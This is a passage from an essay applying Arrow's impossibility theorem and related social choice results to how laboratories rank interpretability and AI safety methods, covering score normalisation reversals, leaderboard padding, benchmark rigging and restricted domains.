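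The two laboratories faced Kuhn's problem when one valued a point of faithfulness at one researcher-day and the other at four, because the scores alone cannot determine which exchange rate is right. They would face Arrow's problem if they kept only the ranking on each criterion and not the scores. Okasha concludes that richer measurements, used as Sen proposed, can avoid Arrow's result, but that scientists who use them this way are likely to face Kuhn's problem again.

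### What the conditions require of a score table

Arrow's theorem assumes, separately from its five conditions, that f takes only a profile as input. This means f must give the same overall ranking for any two score tables that put the methods in the same order on every criterion. In the invented table, the overall ranking would have to stay the same if circuit analysis led the probe on faithfulness by a tenth of a point instead of ten points. A laboratory that decides how many days each point of faithfulness is worth is therefore not using the kind of rule Arrow's theorem covers.

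The framework also assumes that each criterion can compare every pair of methods. Okasha admits that this is doubtful for scope. If one theory has more scope than another only when it implies everything the other does and more, many pairs of theories will not be comparable. He accepts the assumption as a reasonable idealisation, and notes that the theorem also holds under a weaker version of it. Interpretability methods raise a similar difficulty. A circuit may explain how a model identifies indirect objects, while a probe may detect harmful requests, and neither covers what the other does. Researchers could count the behaviours each method covers, but that would measure something slightly different.

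Okasha sees no general reason to limit in advance how the criteria may rank the theories, so he accepts unrestricted domain. He allows for exceptions where two criteria are linked, for instance if every gain in simplicity meant a loss of accuracy. The condition suits a laboratory that chooses its rule before running any tests, since it doesn't yet know which profile it will get. It is less suitable for comparing different settings of one SAE design, because fewer active features usually mean worse reconstruction. Unrestricted domain is also the easiest condition to challenge when criteria replace voters, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an argument by Michael Morreau that the theorem does not apply to theory choice.

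Weak Pareto seems undeniable to Okasha, and there seems to be little reason to reject it for safety methods as long as the criteria measure what they should. It is even weaker than respect for dominance. If two probes differ only in that one takes a day longer, the slower one is dominated, but weak Pareto doesn't require a rule to rank it lower, because the faster one is not strictly better on every criterion.

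Independence means that changes in one method's results must not affect how two other methods compare. The average-rank rule breaks this condition even when no method joins or leaves the table. Suppose the panel lowers its simplicity rating for the SAE from 8 to 5 in the invented table, where the three methods tie. Circuit analysis then moves up to first place on simplicity, and its average rank becomes 1.67. The probe's average rank is still 2, so circuit analysis moves ahead of it, although neither method's own results have changed. Okasha finds the condition intuitive because a rational choice between two theories should not depend on irrelevant facts. That argument assumes that a third theory's results are irrelevant, which critics of the condition dispute.

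Non-dictatorship is less obviously right for criteria than for voters, because a criterion that always prevails may simply be the most important one. Okasha considers a strict empiricist who always prefers the theory that fits the data better and uses simplicity and other criteria only to break ties. This rule meets all of Arrow's other conditions. Okasha objects that with more than two criteria, the empiricist must rank them all by priority, and it is unclear whether simplicity or scope should come second. Okasha's more serious objection is that real data contain noise. A theory that fits every data point is probably fitting some of the errors too, so the best fit is not always desirable.

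Both objections carry over to a laboratory that puts faithfulness first. It would have to rank a method that scores 80.1 and takes 200 days above one that scores 80 and takes 20, even if repeating the test could easily reverse the order. The rule is more reasonable when the leading criterion is coarse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, for example, treat an explanation that is not falsifiable as invalid, whatever its other virtues. A laboratory that follows them makes falsifiability a dictator in Arrow's sense, which is acceptable. But most serious candidates will pass, and the laboratory still has to rank them. If that ranking must respect dominance and meet Arrow's other conditions, the theorem applies again to the remaining criteria, and one of them must take priority over the rest.

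### One table, two methods or one winner

A laboratory can rank the methods in a table it already has without contradicting Arrow's theorem. Even in Condorcet's profile, it could put A first, B second and C third. This ranking satisfies weak Pareto because no method beats another on all three criteria. It can't violate independence, which only concerns how a rule treats different profiles. It matches the ranking by faithfulness, but a match in one profile does not make faithfulness a dictator. Gordienko and colleagues make the related point that the theorem does not apply directly to a benchmark that cannot produce every possible profile.

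The difficulty comes when someone asks the laboratory why it chose that order and not B, C, A. An answer such as "faithfulness matters most" is a general principle that also has consequences for other tables. A coherent ranking, as defined here, has to follow from the scores and openly stated priorities, so the laboratory does need something like a rule, though perhaps not one that covers all 2,197 profiles.

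In 1976, Robert Parks, and separately Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, also proved impossibility theorems for a single profile. These theorems replace independence with a requirement that two pairs of methods get the same verdict if every criterion ranks them the same way. Suppose x is more faithful than y but takes longer, and z is more faithful than w but takes longer. If x ranks above y, then z must rank above w. A laboratory with actual scores has good reason to reject this requirement, because x might be twenty points more faithful than y and take one day longer, while z is one point more faithful than w and takes twenty days longer.

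Arrow's theorem does not apply when there are only two methods, because a cycle needs at least three. Endriss and Grandi (2016), in *Graph Aggregation*, name this as one of the theorem's only two exceptions, the other being dictatorship. With two methods, a majority of the criteria gives a good ranking. May's 1952 theorem, as the *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* present it, shows that majority is the only rule for two alternatives that treats all voters alike, treats both alternatives alike and responds positively to added support, so that one voter's change of mind can break a tie. Treating all voters alike is questionable when the voters are criteria, because a laboratory may well think that faithfulness should count for more than cheapness. Many rules are then acceptable, so Kuhn's problem remains even with two methods.

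Okasha notices that Kuhn's own examples mostly involve two theories, such as oxygen against phlogiston or the Sun-centred against the Earth-centred system. He doubts that this lets science in general escape Arrow's result. Climate scientists compare many models at once, and a researcher who finds that two variables are correlated must consider at least three explanations, since either variable may cause the other or something else may cause both. Comparisons of safety methods also vary in the number of options. Google DeepMind's decision about SAEs depended largely on a comparison with ordinary probes, whereas SAEBench compares seven designs. A laboratory cannot always avoid the problem by dividing a large comparison into a series of small ones, because with Condorcet's profile the outcome depends on the order of the series.

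Someone who only wants the best method needs only a choice function, which picks the best method or methods from any set of candidates, rather than a full ranking. Arrow's theorem concerns full rankings, but Okasha reports that versions of it also hold for choice functions if the choices must meet some quite reasonable requirements. Cinà and Endriss, in *A Syntactic Proof of Arrow's Theorem in a Modal Logic*, work out a formal proof for rules that only make choices.

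A laboratory can produce a ranking from repeated choices by choosing the best method, removing it from the list, and choosing again from those that remain until none is left. The independence condition also has a counterpart for rules that choose winners. If a rule chooses x and not y in one profile, it must not choose y in any other profile where every criterion ranks x and y as before.

Picking a single winner from the cycle in Condorcet's profile is already a step towards a dictator. Suppose the rule chooses A alone. C is better than A on simplicity and cheapness, and A is better than C only on faithfulness. If B then moves to the bottom of all three rankings, the order of A and C stays the same on every criterion. The rule can't choose C, because it chose A over C before, and it shouldn't choose B, which is now worst on everything. So it must choose A again, which means faithfulness alone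 overrules the other two criteria on this pair. If the rule had chosen B in the original profile, cheapness would have overruled the other two on some pair, and if it had chosen C, simplicity would have.

The rule could name all three as joint winners. Theorists have looked for a general solution of this kind by allowing ties that are not transitive, so that A can tie with C and C with B while A still beats B. This keeps choices independent of the path. But the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that every such rule that meets Arrow's other conditions creates what he called a *liberum veto* oligarchy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Some group of criteria prevails whenever all its members agree, and each member can block any strict verdict against it. If the group includes faithfulness, simplicity and cheapness, no method in the invented table can rank above another, so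 the laboratory still has all three candidates.

A laboratory that gives up independence can name a winner by average rank, and one that never has to justify its choices across different sets of methods can escape some of the other requirements. Both do so by dropping a premise, since asking for less than a full ranking is not enough on its own. Five premises are open to question when the voters are criteria: that a third method's results are irrelevant to comparing two others, that every profile is possible, that only the order on each criterion counts and nothing is comparable across criteria, that no criterion may take absolute priority, and that the overall ranking must cover every pair. Applying the theorem to real methods also assumes that the scores measure what they are supposed to.

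## Whether other methods in the comparison should matter

Researchers often give up the independence condition without noticing, by averaging ranks or by rescaling scores using the best and worst results in the table. The order of two methods can then depend on which other methods are in the comparison.

### How a third method reverses two others

Suppose three criteria rank A above B and two rank B above A. A's ranks add up to 7 and B's to 8, so the average-rank rule puts A first. A laboratory then adds C, which is worse than B on every criterion:

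| Place | Three criteria | Two criteria |
|---|---|---|
| First | A | B |
| Second | B | C |
| Third | C | A |

B's ranks still add up to 8, but A's now add up to 9 because A has dropped to third on two criteria. B therefore takes first place, even though neither A's nor B's scores have changed and nobody would choose C over B.

Rules that use the scores themselves can have the same problem. Min-max scaling turns each score x into (x − min) / (max − min), where min and max are the worst and best scores on that criterion, so that every criterion runs from 0 to 1. In this invented example, higher scores are better and both criteria have equal weight:

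| Method | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Scaled sum without D | Scaled sum with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.58 | 1.50 | 1.88 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| D | 0.00 | 0.40 | – | 0.63 |

Adding D puts B first, even though A dominates D. D's score of zero on criterion 1 widens the range of scores from 0.20 to 0.80, so A's scaled lead over B shrinks from 0.50 to 0.125. B's scaled lead over A on criterion 2 stays at about 0.17. Min-max scaling therefore determines how much a gain on one criterion counts against a loss on the other, and adding a method with an extreme score changes that tradeoff.

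A z-score is (x − mean) / standard deviation, where the mean and standard deviation are calculated over all the methods in the table. The mean cancels out in a comparison of A with B, but the standard deviation does not. Without D, A leads by 1.22 standard deviations on criterion 1 and B leads by 0.38 on criterion 2. With D, the leads are 0.32 and 0.44, so B again moves ahead. In a long table, one extreme method affects the standard deviation less than it affects the range, but the comparison of A with B still depends on the other methods.

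TOPSIS, the Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution, is a more elaborate rule from the study of decisions with several criteria. It has four steps:

1. Divide each score by the square root of the sum of squared scores on that criterion, then multiply by the criterion's weight.
2. Build an ideal point from the best value on each criterion, and an anti-ideal point from the worst.
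3. Measure each method's straight-line distance to the ideal point, S⁺, and to the anti-ideal point, S⁻.
4. Rank the methods by S⁻ / (S⁺ + S⁻), with higher values better.

The other methods affect the result through the sums in the first step and the two points in the second. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the same four methods produce the opposite reversal. B leads A by 0.863 to 0.843 without D, but adding D puts A ahead by 0.909 to 0.899. This happens because D's zero on criterion 1 moves the anti-ideal point far down on that criterion, where A is stronger than B.

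None of these rules can rank a method below one that it dominates, whichever other methods are in the table. Reversals happen only between two methods that are each better on some criterion, but those are the pairs that a laboratory needs a rule to rank.

### Explanation benchmarks that use these rules

Rules of this kind are common in comparisons of saliency methods, which mark the parts of an input, such as the pixels of an image, that most influenced a model's answer. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, a benchmark of 17 such methods on 20 metrics, grouped under faithfulness, robustness and complexity. LATEC uses ranks because the raw scores have no meaning of their own and can have extremely skewed distributions. For each metric, it combines a method's scores across datasets and models and ranks the methods on the result, then averages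 the ranks within each criterion.

Klein and colleagues do not merge the criteria into one verdict, but they recommend a method called Expected Gradients as a first choice in many situations because it was consistently near the top for faithfulness and robustness. It came last on all three complexity metrics for images, though they doubt that those metrics match what people find easy to understand.

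Removing three of the 17 methods from LATEC's published ranks for robustness on images reverses the order of two others. Vanilla Gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel, has an average rank of 5.5 over six metrics, and GradCAM, which highlights broader regions, has 6.5. The three methods work only on Transformers because they use attention, a kind of internal weight that other networks lack. A laboratory with a convolutional network, an older design for images, cannot use them. If it ranks the remaining 14 again, GradCAM has an average of 4.5 and Vanilla Gradient 4.83.

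Vanilla Gradient is better than GradCAM on five of the six metrics, with or without the attention methods. On four of those five, some attention methods ranked between the two, so removing them cuts Vanilla Gradient's lead to one place. GradCAM's lead on the sixth metric only falls from eight places to seven. Across the 14 remaining methods, removing the attention methods reverses the order of just 4 of the 91 pairs, all of them adjacent in the ranking of the 14.

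*Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction* (Ma, Madzia-Madzou and colleagues, 2026) applied LATEC's approach to a model that predicts patient outcomes from scans. It compared 13 methods on 24 metrics and added a fourth criterion, plausibility, for how well the highlighted areas match clinically relevant anatomy. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT were in the top three for faithfulness, complexity and plausibility. Expected Gradients did well mainly on robustness, and its average rank for faithfulness was only 7.7. The data, the model and the metrics all differed from LATEC's, and any of them could explain the change. But ranks make the two studies harder to compare, since 7.7 among 13 methods does not mean the same as 7.7 among 17.

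*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky et al., 2026) compared 13 methods on 17 metrics, using models that classify documents, extract information from them or answer questions about them. It also averaged ranks, because a metric's values can differ in scale between datasets or models. Occlusion, which hides parts of the input and measures the effect, came out as the most faithful and interpretable method overall. The comparison left out one candidate, Attention Flow, because the method took too much computation on long documents. A team with more computing power might have included it, and its results could have changed the other methods' average ranks.

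Saifullah and colleagues also test whether the difference between two methods is statistically significant. Each test uses only those two methods' results, but the team corrects for the number of pairs it tests. Thirteen methods make 78 pairs and fourteen make 91, so adding a method raises the standard of evidence for every pair. This dependence on the other methods is easier to defend, because someone who tests more pairs is more likely to find a difference by chance.

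*Unpacking the Evaluators* (Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia, November 2026) examines metrics that compare a saliency map with an annotation (a region, boundary, box or point) of the relevant object. It ranks combinations of saliency method and annotation type by their average z-score, because some metrics measure overlap from 0 to 1 and others measure distances with no upper limit. This analysis uses four of fifteen saliency methods, selected to represent different patterns of highlighting. Another four would probably have had a different spread of scores on each metric, so the same raw score would have had a different z-score.

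*Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo, 2025) merges the explanations from three methods, LIME, SHAP and Anchor, into one. It uses TOPSIS to give more weight to the methods that score better on complexity, faithfulness and stability. With only three methods, each contributes a large part of the sums in the first step of TOPSIS, and many of the scores are the best or worst on their criterion. Replacing Anchor with another method could therefore change how much LIME counts relative to SHAP.

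### Stability and padding

One reason to want independence is that people act on rankings. A laboratory that has trained its staff to use A because A ranked above B should not have to reconsider when someone publishes a method that nobody would use. The laboratory should reconsider if new tests show that A is less faithful than it seemed, but adding C or D in the examples above involves no new test of A or B.

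Independence also protects a ranking from people who pad the field with extra entries. In the example with five criteria, C could be a slightly worse copy of B that B's developers submitted on purpose. Suppose p criteria favour A, q favour B, and the developers add k copies that rank directly below B on every criterion. The rank sums are

A: p + q(k + 2)
B: 2p + q,

so B wins when q(k + 1) > p. If nine out of ten criteria favour A, nine copies are enough to put B first. Copies have no effect on the order of A and B if the laboratory compares them by a majority of the criteria or by a weighted sum with fixed weights and units.

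Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, measured how exposed the benchmarks of the time were to added entries. They studied eleven that ranked AI models by mean win rate, the average share of other models that a model beats on each task. Without ties, this gives the same order as the average-rank rule. For a benchmark with n tasks and m models, they defined diversity as

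W = 1 − 12Σ / (n²(m³ − m)),

where Σ adds up the squared differences between each model's rank sum and the average rank sum. W is 0 when all tasks rank the models identically and close to 1 when their rankings are unrelated. The five criteria above have a diversity of 0.72 once C is included.

To measure sensitivity, Zhang and Hardt ranked only the top fifth of the models, then searched the other four-fifths for the set whose addition would change that order most. In more than half of the benchmarks, some model moved by at least half the maximum possible distance. In seven of the eleven benchmarks, though, half the maximum was only two places, because there were 26 models and the top fifth had about five. They searched for the worst case, so the results show how much someone could deliberately change a ranking rather than how much rankings usually change when new models arrive.

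More diverse benchmarks were generally more sensitive, with a correlation of 0.61 when sensitivity was measured as the share of pairs that changed order and 0.50 when it was measured as the largest move. Some link is unavoidable, because if every task ranks two models in the same order, no third model can reverse them. A benchmark that repeats one task a hundred times is therefore perfectly stable. Dropping tasks whose rankings differ from the rest could make a benchmark more stable, but users would lose the information those tasks provided.

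HELM, the source of three of the eleven benchmarks, has since changed its rule. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, report that a 2025 edition, HELM Capabilities, used mean scores, partly because win rates depend on which models are in the comparison. But they also found an advantage of win rates. They considered a developer who trains a model on the test questions for some tasks, and calculated the smallest number of tasks that would put the model first. Their calculations covered 22 models on MMLU and 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The median results were:

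| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Majority of tasks on each pair | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

A weak model can raise its mean score a great deal by improving on a few tasks where it had done badly, but to raise its mean win rate as much, it has to overtake strong rivals across most of the benchmark. Gordienko and colleagues also prove that, under mean win rate, finding the set of tasks that requires the least training is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This gives little protection in practice, because they solved the real cases above with standard optimisation software.

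Their calculations assume that the developer can get a perfect score on any task it trains on, and that no other entries change. They therefore don't account for padding, which can distort mean win rate. Organisers who control which models enter have less reason to worry about padding than those who run an open leaderboard. An open leaderboard can also fill with copies even when nobody intends to cheat. The 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard came from only 718 accounts, and many were closely related variants.

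Another way to manipulate a ranking is to misreport results on a criterion. This could happen if a laboratory asked a different expert to rank the methods on each criterion and some experts had a favourite method. In *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, Lederer (2026) assumes that each person wants the overall ranking to disagree with their own on as few pairs as possible. He proves that, with at least five alternatives and an even number of people, no rule can treat everyone alike, respect unanimous preferences and ensure that nobody can gain by misreporting their ranking. The same holds for four alternatives if the number of people is a multiple of four.

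Average ranks do especially badly by one of Lederer's measures, because someone who would get their way on no pair of methods by being honest can sometimes get their way on at least one by lying. This matters less for criteria that a computer measures reproducibly, since nobody has to take an expert's word for the ranking.

### Information that independence discards

In *Arrow's theorem and theory choice*, Rizza (2014) argues that the independence condition is the mistake. Each criterion ranks the methods in order, such as A, B, C. A rule that meets the condition must compare A with B, B with C and A with C separately, so it doesn't use the transitivity of each criterion's ranking.

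This loses the difference between Condorcet's profile, where every criterion has a clear first, second and third, and a profile where the criteria are themselves cyclic. If two criteria put A above B, B above C and C above A, and a third reverses all three pairs, the majority counts are the same as in Condorcet's profile. A cycle would be a reasonable verdict for those cyclic criteria, but majority rule also gives it for Condorcet's profile.

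Rizza takes this diagnosis from the mathematician Donald Saari, whose *Connecting and Resolving Sen's and Arrow's Theorems* traces Arrow's theorem and a related one by Sen to the same elementary cause. Saari proposes a weaker condition, under which the overall order of two methods may depend on how each criterion ranks them and on how many other methods it places between them. The average-rank rule meets this condition, and independence is the only one of Arrow's conditions that it breaks. Rizza concludes that Arrow's theorem does not threaten rational theory choice. His solution works even when scientists have only rankings, unlike Okasha's, which requires richer measurements.

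Rizza is right that the condition discards information, but that information may be about which other methods were included rather than about the two being compared. In the example with five criteria, C ranks between B and A on two of them, so B's lead over A counts double there. That lead could be large, with scores of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10 for B, C and A, or small, with scores of 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50. If C is a copy of B, its position is no evidence of how far A is behind. In LATEC, Vanilla Gradient's lead over GradCAM depended on how many attention methods the researchers had included.

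If nobody has padded the comparison with extra methods, the other methods' scores can still help show how large a gap is. Suppose A leads B by ten points on an unfamiliar metric. That lead is remarkable if fifty other methods all score within two points of one another, but ordinary if their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. When a metric's units mean nothing by themselves, as Klein and colleagues say of theirs, the spread of results may be the best available guide to the size of a gap.

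Some economists have a similar complaint about Arrow's original setting. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) calls the condition "an unfortunate idea" and blames the influence of logical positivism, a philosophy that distrusted claims nobody could check by observation. It argues that this influence left economists without an accepted language for discussing information about people's welfare beyond what their choices reveal.

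But the importance of a lead depends on what the laboratory wants to do. If few methods reach a faithfulness of 80, then 80 is probably hard to reach, but a laboratory may need only 65. Ranks and z-scores would still treat the unusual lead as important.

### Fixing the reference set

A laboratory can use other methods to set its scales without letting each new method reorder the rest, if it chooses a reference set once and keeps the resulting scales when new methods arrive. With min-max scaling, for example, it could set a random explanation's score to 0 and an established method's score to 1. A new method that does worse than the random explanation then gets a negative score, and the other methods' scores stay the same.

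Some existing evaluations already do parts of this. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert et al., 2023) included three dummy methods, such as random saliency maps, as references alongside nine real ones. Loss recovered, a metric in SAEBench, has fixed end points, so an SAE's score does not depend on which other SAEs are in the comparison.

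The equivalent for ranks is a fixed panel of methods. Each candidate's score on a criterion is the share of the panel that it beats, and its overall score is the average of these shares. Submitting copies of B no longer helps B, because the copies do not join the panel. The order of two candidates depends only on their own results against the panel. Arrow's theorem does not apply, because the rule uses each candidate's position relative to the panel as well as the order of the candidates.

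A fixed reference set makes a ranking stable, but someone still has to justify the choice of set. If the laboratory fixes its min-max scales using A, B and C, A stays ahead of B by 1.83 to 1.50 whatever anyone adds later. If it also uses D, B stays ahead by 1.88 to 1.83. Similarly, a panel drawn from LATEC's 17 methods favours Vanilla Gradient if it includes the attention methods and GradCAM if it leaves them out. A laboratory with a convolutional network has a reason to leave them out, but it should decide before it sees which method benefits.

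Panels also have practical drawbacks. Two candidates that beat the same panel members on each criterion get the same score, even if one candidate is better than the other on every criterion. This breaks weak Pareto, although a larger panel makes such ties less likely. A panel also goes out of date once most new methods beat every member. The organisers then need a stronger panel, and changing it can reverse old verdicts. If they number each version and publish the scores behind it, users can at least see whether a method moved in the ranking because of its own results or because of the new panel.

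## Which score tables are possible

A laboratory that wants to keep the independence condition could instead question unrestricted domain, which requires a rule to handle every logically possible profile. If some profiles can never occur, it doesn't matter whether a rule fails on them.

The demand covers far more cases than anyone will meet. Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, notes that seven theories have 47,293 possible rankings if ties are allowed, so two criteria can produce about 2.2 billion profiles. His small invented model of science also has seven theories and two criteria (simplicity and fit to the data), but only 511 possible bodies of data. Each body of data gives one profile, so at most 511 profiles can occur.

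### Criteria with only one possible ranking

Part of the reason is that simplicity ranks the seven theories in the same order whatever the data are. Morreau argues that real science has such criteria too, and calls them rigid. A statistical model with two adjustable parameters has fewer than a model with three, and no observation could reverse this. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* gives scope as another example. General relativity has more scope than Newton's theory, so a rule doesn't need to handle profiles that rank them in the opposite order.

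Scores for fit can change with the data, but some combinations are impossible. Every straight line is a parabola with one parameter set to zero, so the best parabola fits any data at least as well as the best straight line.

Okasha accepted unrestricted domain in 2011, but in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality* (2015) he concedes most of Morreau's point, with some doubt about when a changed theory still counts as the same theory. The philosopher David Hull held that "Darwinian theory" names a line of ideas descending from Darwin, and such a line could have become simpler or more complicated than it did. Okasha's main objection to Morreau is that ruling out some profiles does not by itself make an acceptable rule possible, because theorists have proved Arrow's result for many smaller sets of profiles. Some restrictions, such as single-peaked rankings, do make one possible, but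 Okasha knew of no theorem for the case where one criterion is rigid and another can rank the theories in any order.

### What one fixed ranking allows

If one criterion's ranking never changes and is not a tie between all the alternatives, some rule meets all of Arrow's other conditions. *The limitations of the Arrovian consistency of domains with a fixed preference* (Nguyen, 2019) points out that this follows from a 2006 theorem by Sakai and Shimoji.

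Suppose simplicity always ranks three theories T1, T2, T3, while accuracy can rank them in any of the 13 possible ways. One rule always puts T1 first and lets accuracy order T2 and T3. It meets each condition:

- **Ordering:** T1 is on top and accuracy supplies a ranking of the other two, so there are no cycles or gaps.
- **Weak Pareto:** The criteria can only agree on an order that matches simplicity. If both put T1 above another theory, so does the rule. If both put T2 above T3, the rule follows accuracy and does the same.
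- **Independence:** T1's place never changes, and the order of T2 and T3 depends only on how accuracy ranks those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** The rule overrides simplicity when T3 is more accurate than T2, and overrides accuracy when T2 is more accurate than T1.

The drawback is that T1 comes first even when it is the least accurate of the three. No other rule does much better. Suppose accuracy never ties two theories. Independence then requires a rule to fix in advance, for each pair, what happens when the two criteria disagree, which can be that simplicity prevails, accuracy prevails, or the theories tie. With three pairs, there are 27 possible rules. Only six of them always produce a consistent ranking, and two of those six make one criterion a dictator. Under each of the other four, simplicity decides between T1 and T3 and settles one other pair, so accuracy can decide at most the remaining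 pair.

The economist John Weymark had already found a similar drawback. Okasha reports his result that, when both criteria rank the theories without ties, one criterion alone decides at least one pair in every group of three. Nguyen proves a version for any number of criteria. For any three alternatives, either the fixed criterion decides at least one pair, or a single other criterion decides all three pairs.

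More criteria can influence the ranking when there are more alternatives. Nguyen shows that with n criteria and at least 2n − 1 alternatives, each criterion can decide the order of at least one pair. A laboratory with three criteria and five methods could put the simplest method first, order the next two simplest by faithfulness and order the last two by cheapness. But it would be hard to explain why faithfulness should matter only for the second and third simplest methods.

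Nguyen thinks that rules like these make more sense for a scientist who cares mostly about accuracy but worries about theories that fit the noise in the data. Such a scientist can use simplicity to put overcomplicated theories at the bottom and rank the rest by accuracy. A laboratory could similarly put every explanation longer than ten pages at the bottom and rank the others by faithfulness. This is reasonable if nobody could use a longer explanation. Otherwise the limit is a problem, because an excellent eleven-page explanation would rank below a useless nine-page one.

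### One rule for many comparisons

The rule in the example refers to T1 by name. To use it for other comparisons, a laboratory might restate it as "put the simplest method first and order the rest by accuracy", but this version breaks the independence condition. Suppose T2 is simpler than T3 but less accurate. As long as T1 is the simplest method, T3 ranks above T2. If T1 were more complicated than T2, T2 would come first, even though both criteria still ranked T2 and T3 as before. Removing T1 from the comparison would have the same effect. A fixed ranking therefore avoids the problem only for a fixed list of methods, and most laboratories will want to compare new ones.

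*Theory choice with ordinal grading* (Boyer-Kassem 2026) gives a practical reason to keep unrestricted domain even if simplicity is rigid. Scientists should be able to use one rule for many different theories and criteria, and it would be odd to tell them to switch rules when they stop considering simplicity. Boyer-Kassem can accept the condition more easily than someone who has only rankings, because his rule uses verbal grades such as "good" and "fair". If he had to drop the condition, he would lose only the proof that his preferred rule is the only suitable one.

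Morreau considers a similar idea, that T1, T2 and T3 are labels that stand for different theories on different occasions. This makes more profiles possible, but it also makes the independence condition more demanding, because a rule must treat two different pairs of theories alike whenever the criteria rank them alike. This is a form of neutrality, the requirement used in the single-profile theorems of Parks and of Kemp and Ng. Morreau doubts that neutrality holds across all of science, since simplicity might matter more in physics than in ecology. He finds it more plausible for similar choices within one field.

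Rigid criteria may not help if the rule has to be neutral. Morreau calls a set of profiles rich if every possible way of ranking three theories on the criteria occurs for some three theories in at least one of the profiles. He proves that, with finitely many criteria, no neutral rule for a rich set of profiles satisfies both weak Pareto and non-dictatorship.

His example has two criteria, simplicity and fit, and twelve theories in four groups of three. Each theory's simplicity is fixed. In one group all three theories are equally simple, in another they all differ, and the other two groups have one tie each. For each group, 13 data sets produce the 13 possible rankings by fit. Every combination of a simplicity ranking and a fit ranking therefore occurs in some group, even though no theory's simplicity changes.

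A funder comparing dozens of safety methods could face similar variety. Fixed simplicity rankings would not make a neutral rule work, but the funder has good reason not to want such a rule, because it would ignore the size of the gaps between scores. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar objection from ethics. If everyone prefers to have more money, a neutral rule based on people's preferences must treat a transfer from a rich person to a poor one the same as a transfer from poor to rich.

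### Choosing between readings of a criterion

Kuhn's remark that criteria are ambiguous suggests another way to avoid the troublesome profiles. Okasha responded by splitting an ambiguous criterion into several precise ones. Some philosophers object that this forces every scientist to use all the readings of "simplicity", whereas Kuhn thought that scientists could reasonably choose different ones. These philosophers would let a scientist whose criteria produce a cycle switch to another reading, as long as it gives a ranking close to the first.

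A small change to one criterion's ranking often removes a majority cycle. With three methods, three criteria and no ties, swapping the right two adjacent methods always does. With five methods and three criteria, about 88% of profiles have a consistent majority ranking after at most one such swap.

The cycle in the invented table shows why this is less reassuring than it sounds. Each of these changes removes it:

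| Single change | Resulting majority ranking |
|---|---|
| Circuit analysis moves above the SAE on simplicity | Circuit analysis, probe, SAE |
| The probe moves above circuit analysis on simplicity | Probe, SAE, circuit analysis |
| The SAE moves above the probe on cheapness | SAE, circuit analysis, probe |

Any of the three methods can come first. The laboratory might have a good reason to measure simplicity by the length of an explanation instead of a panel's rating, or cost in computing time instead of researcher-days. But if it looks for a new measure only because the old one produced a cycle, its choice of measure decides the winner. The ranking is then arbitrary because it does not follow from the scores and openly stated priorities.

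### What is fixed for a safety method

Rigidity applies most clearly to finished explanations. An explanation's number of features and length in bits are properties of the explanation, just as the number of parameters is a property of a statistical model. An explanation's faithfulness also depends on the model it is meant to explain.

Methods are different, because the same method produces different explanations for different models. An SAE might give a short explanation of one behaviour and a long one of another, so simplicity is not rigid when the things being ranked are methods. The main criteria differ in what could change their rankings:

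| Criterion | What could change the ranking of methods |
|---|---|
| Whether the method looks for causal steps | Only a change to the method's design |
| Simplicity of the explanations it produces | The model and the behaviour |
| Faithfulness | The model and the behaviour |
| Cost | The size of the model, staff skills and equipment |

Scores can depend on the model. In SAEBench, one advantage of Matryoshka SAEs appeared in Gemma-2-2B but not in Pythia-160M. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's marks, however, depend only on how each method is designed, so they would be the same for any model. Unless someone redesigned a method, a laboratory that used only those marks would have a single score table and would not need a rule that handled others.

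A ranking can also be fixed without anyone knowing it. The number of features in an explanation is easy to count before choosing a rule. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that could generate it. This length is also fixed, but no general procedure can compute it. A laboratory that relies on estimates of it needs a rule that can handle any order the estimates produce, including orders that the true lengths could not have.

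### Criteria linked by definition

Some score tables are impossible because of what the criteria mean. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formulas, log accuracy is the sum of descriptiveness and co-explanation, so an explanation that beats another on both must also be more accurate. One explanation can be better than, worse than or tied with another on each criterion, so three unrelated criteria would allow 27 combinations, but these three allow only 13.

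Because descriptiveness and co-explanation are the two parts of accuracy, a majority vote among the three criteria cannot produce a cycle. If explanation A is more accurate than B, it must also be better on descriptiveness or co-explanation, so it wins on at least two of the three criteria. If A and B are equally accurate, either they tie on both parts or each is better on one, and the vote is a tie. The majority ranking is therefore always the same as the ranking by accuracy.

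Accuracy is a dictator here in Arrow's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a dictator need not have any power. Its example is Zelig, a committee member who adopts the preferences of whoever sits closest to him, and so is always on the winning side of a majority vote in a committee of three. Accuracy has more influence than Zelig, because when descriptiveness and co-explanation disagree, accuracy decides the vote according to the size of the gain on each. A laboratory that takes this vote has in effect ranked explanations by accuracy alone. That may be sensible, but a reader who saw three criteria could easily think the result had three separate sources of support.

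Dropping accuracy removes the duplication, but Arrow's theorem then applies in full again to a rule that uses only the descriptiveness and co-explanation rankings. This is because each criterion can rank three explanations in any order, regardless of how the other ranks them.

### Forced trade-offs

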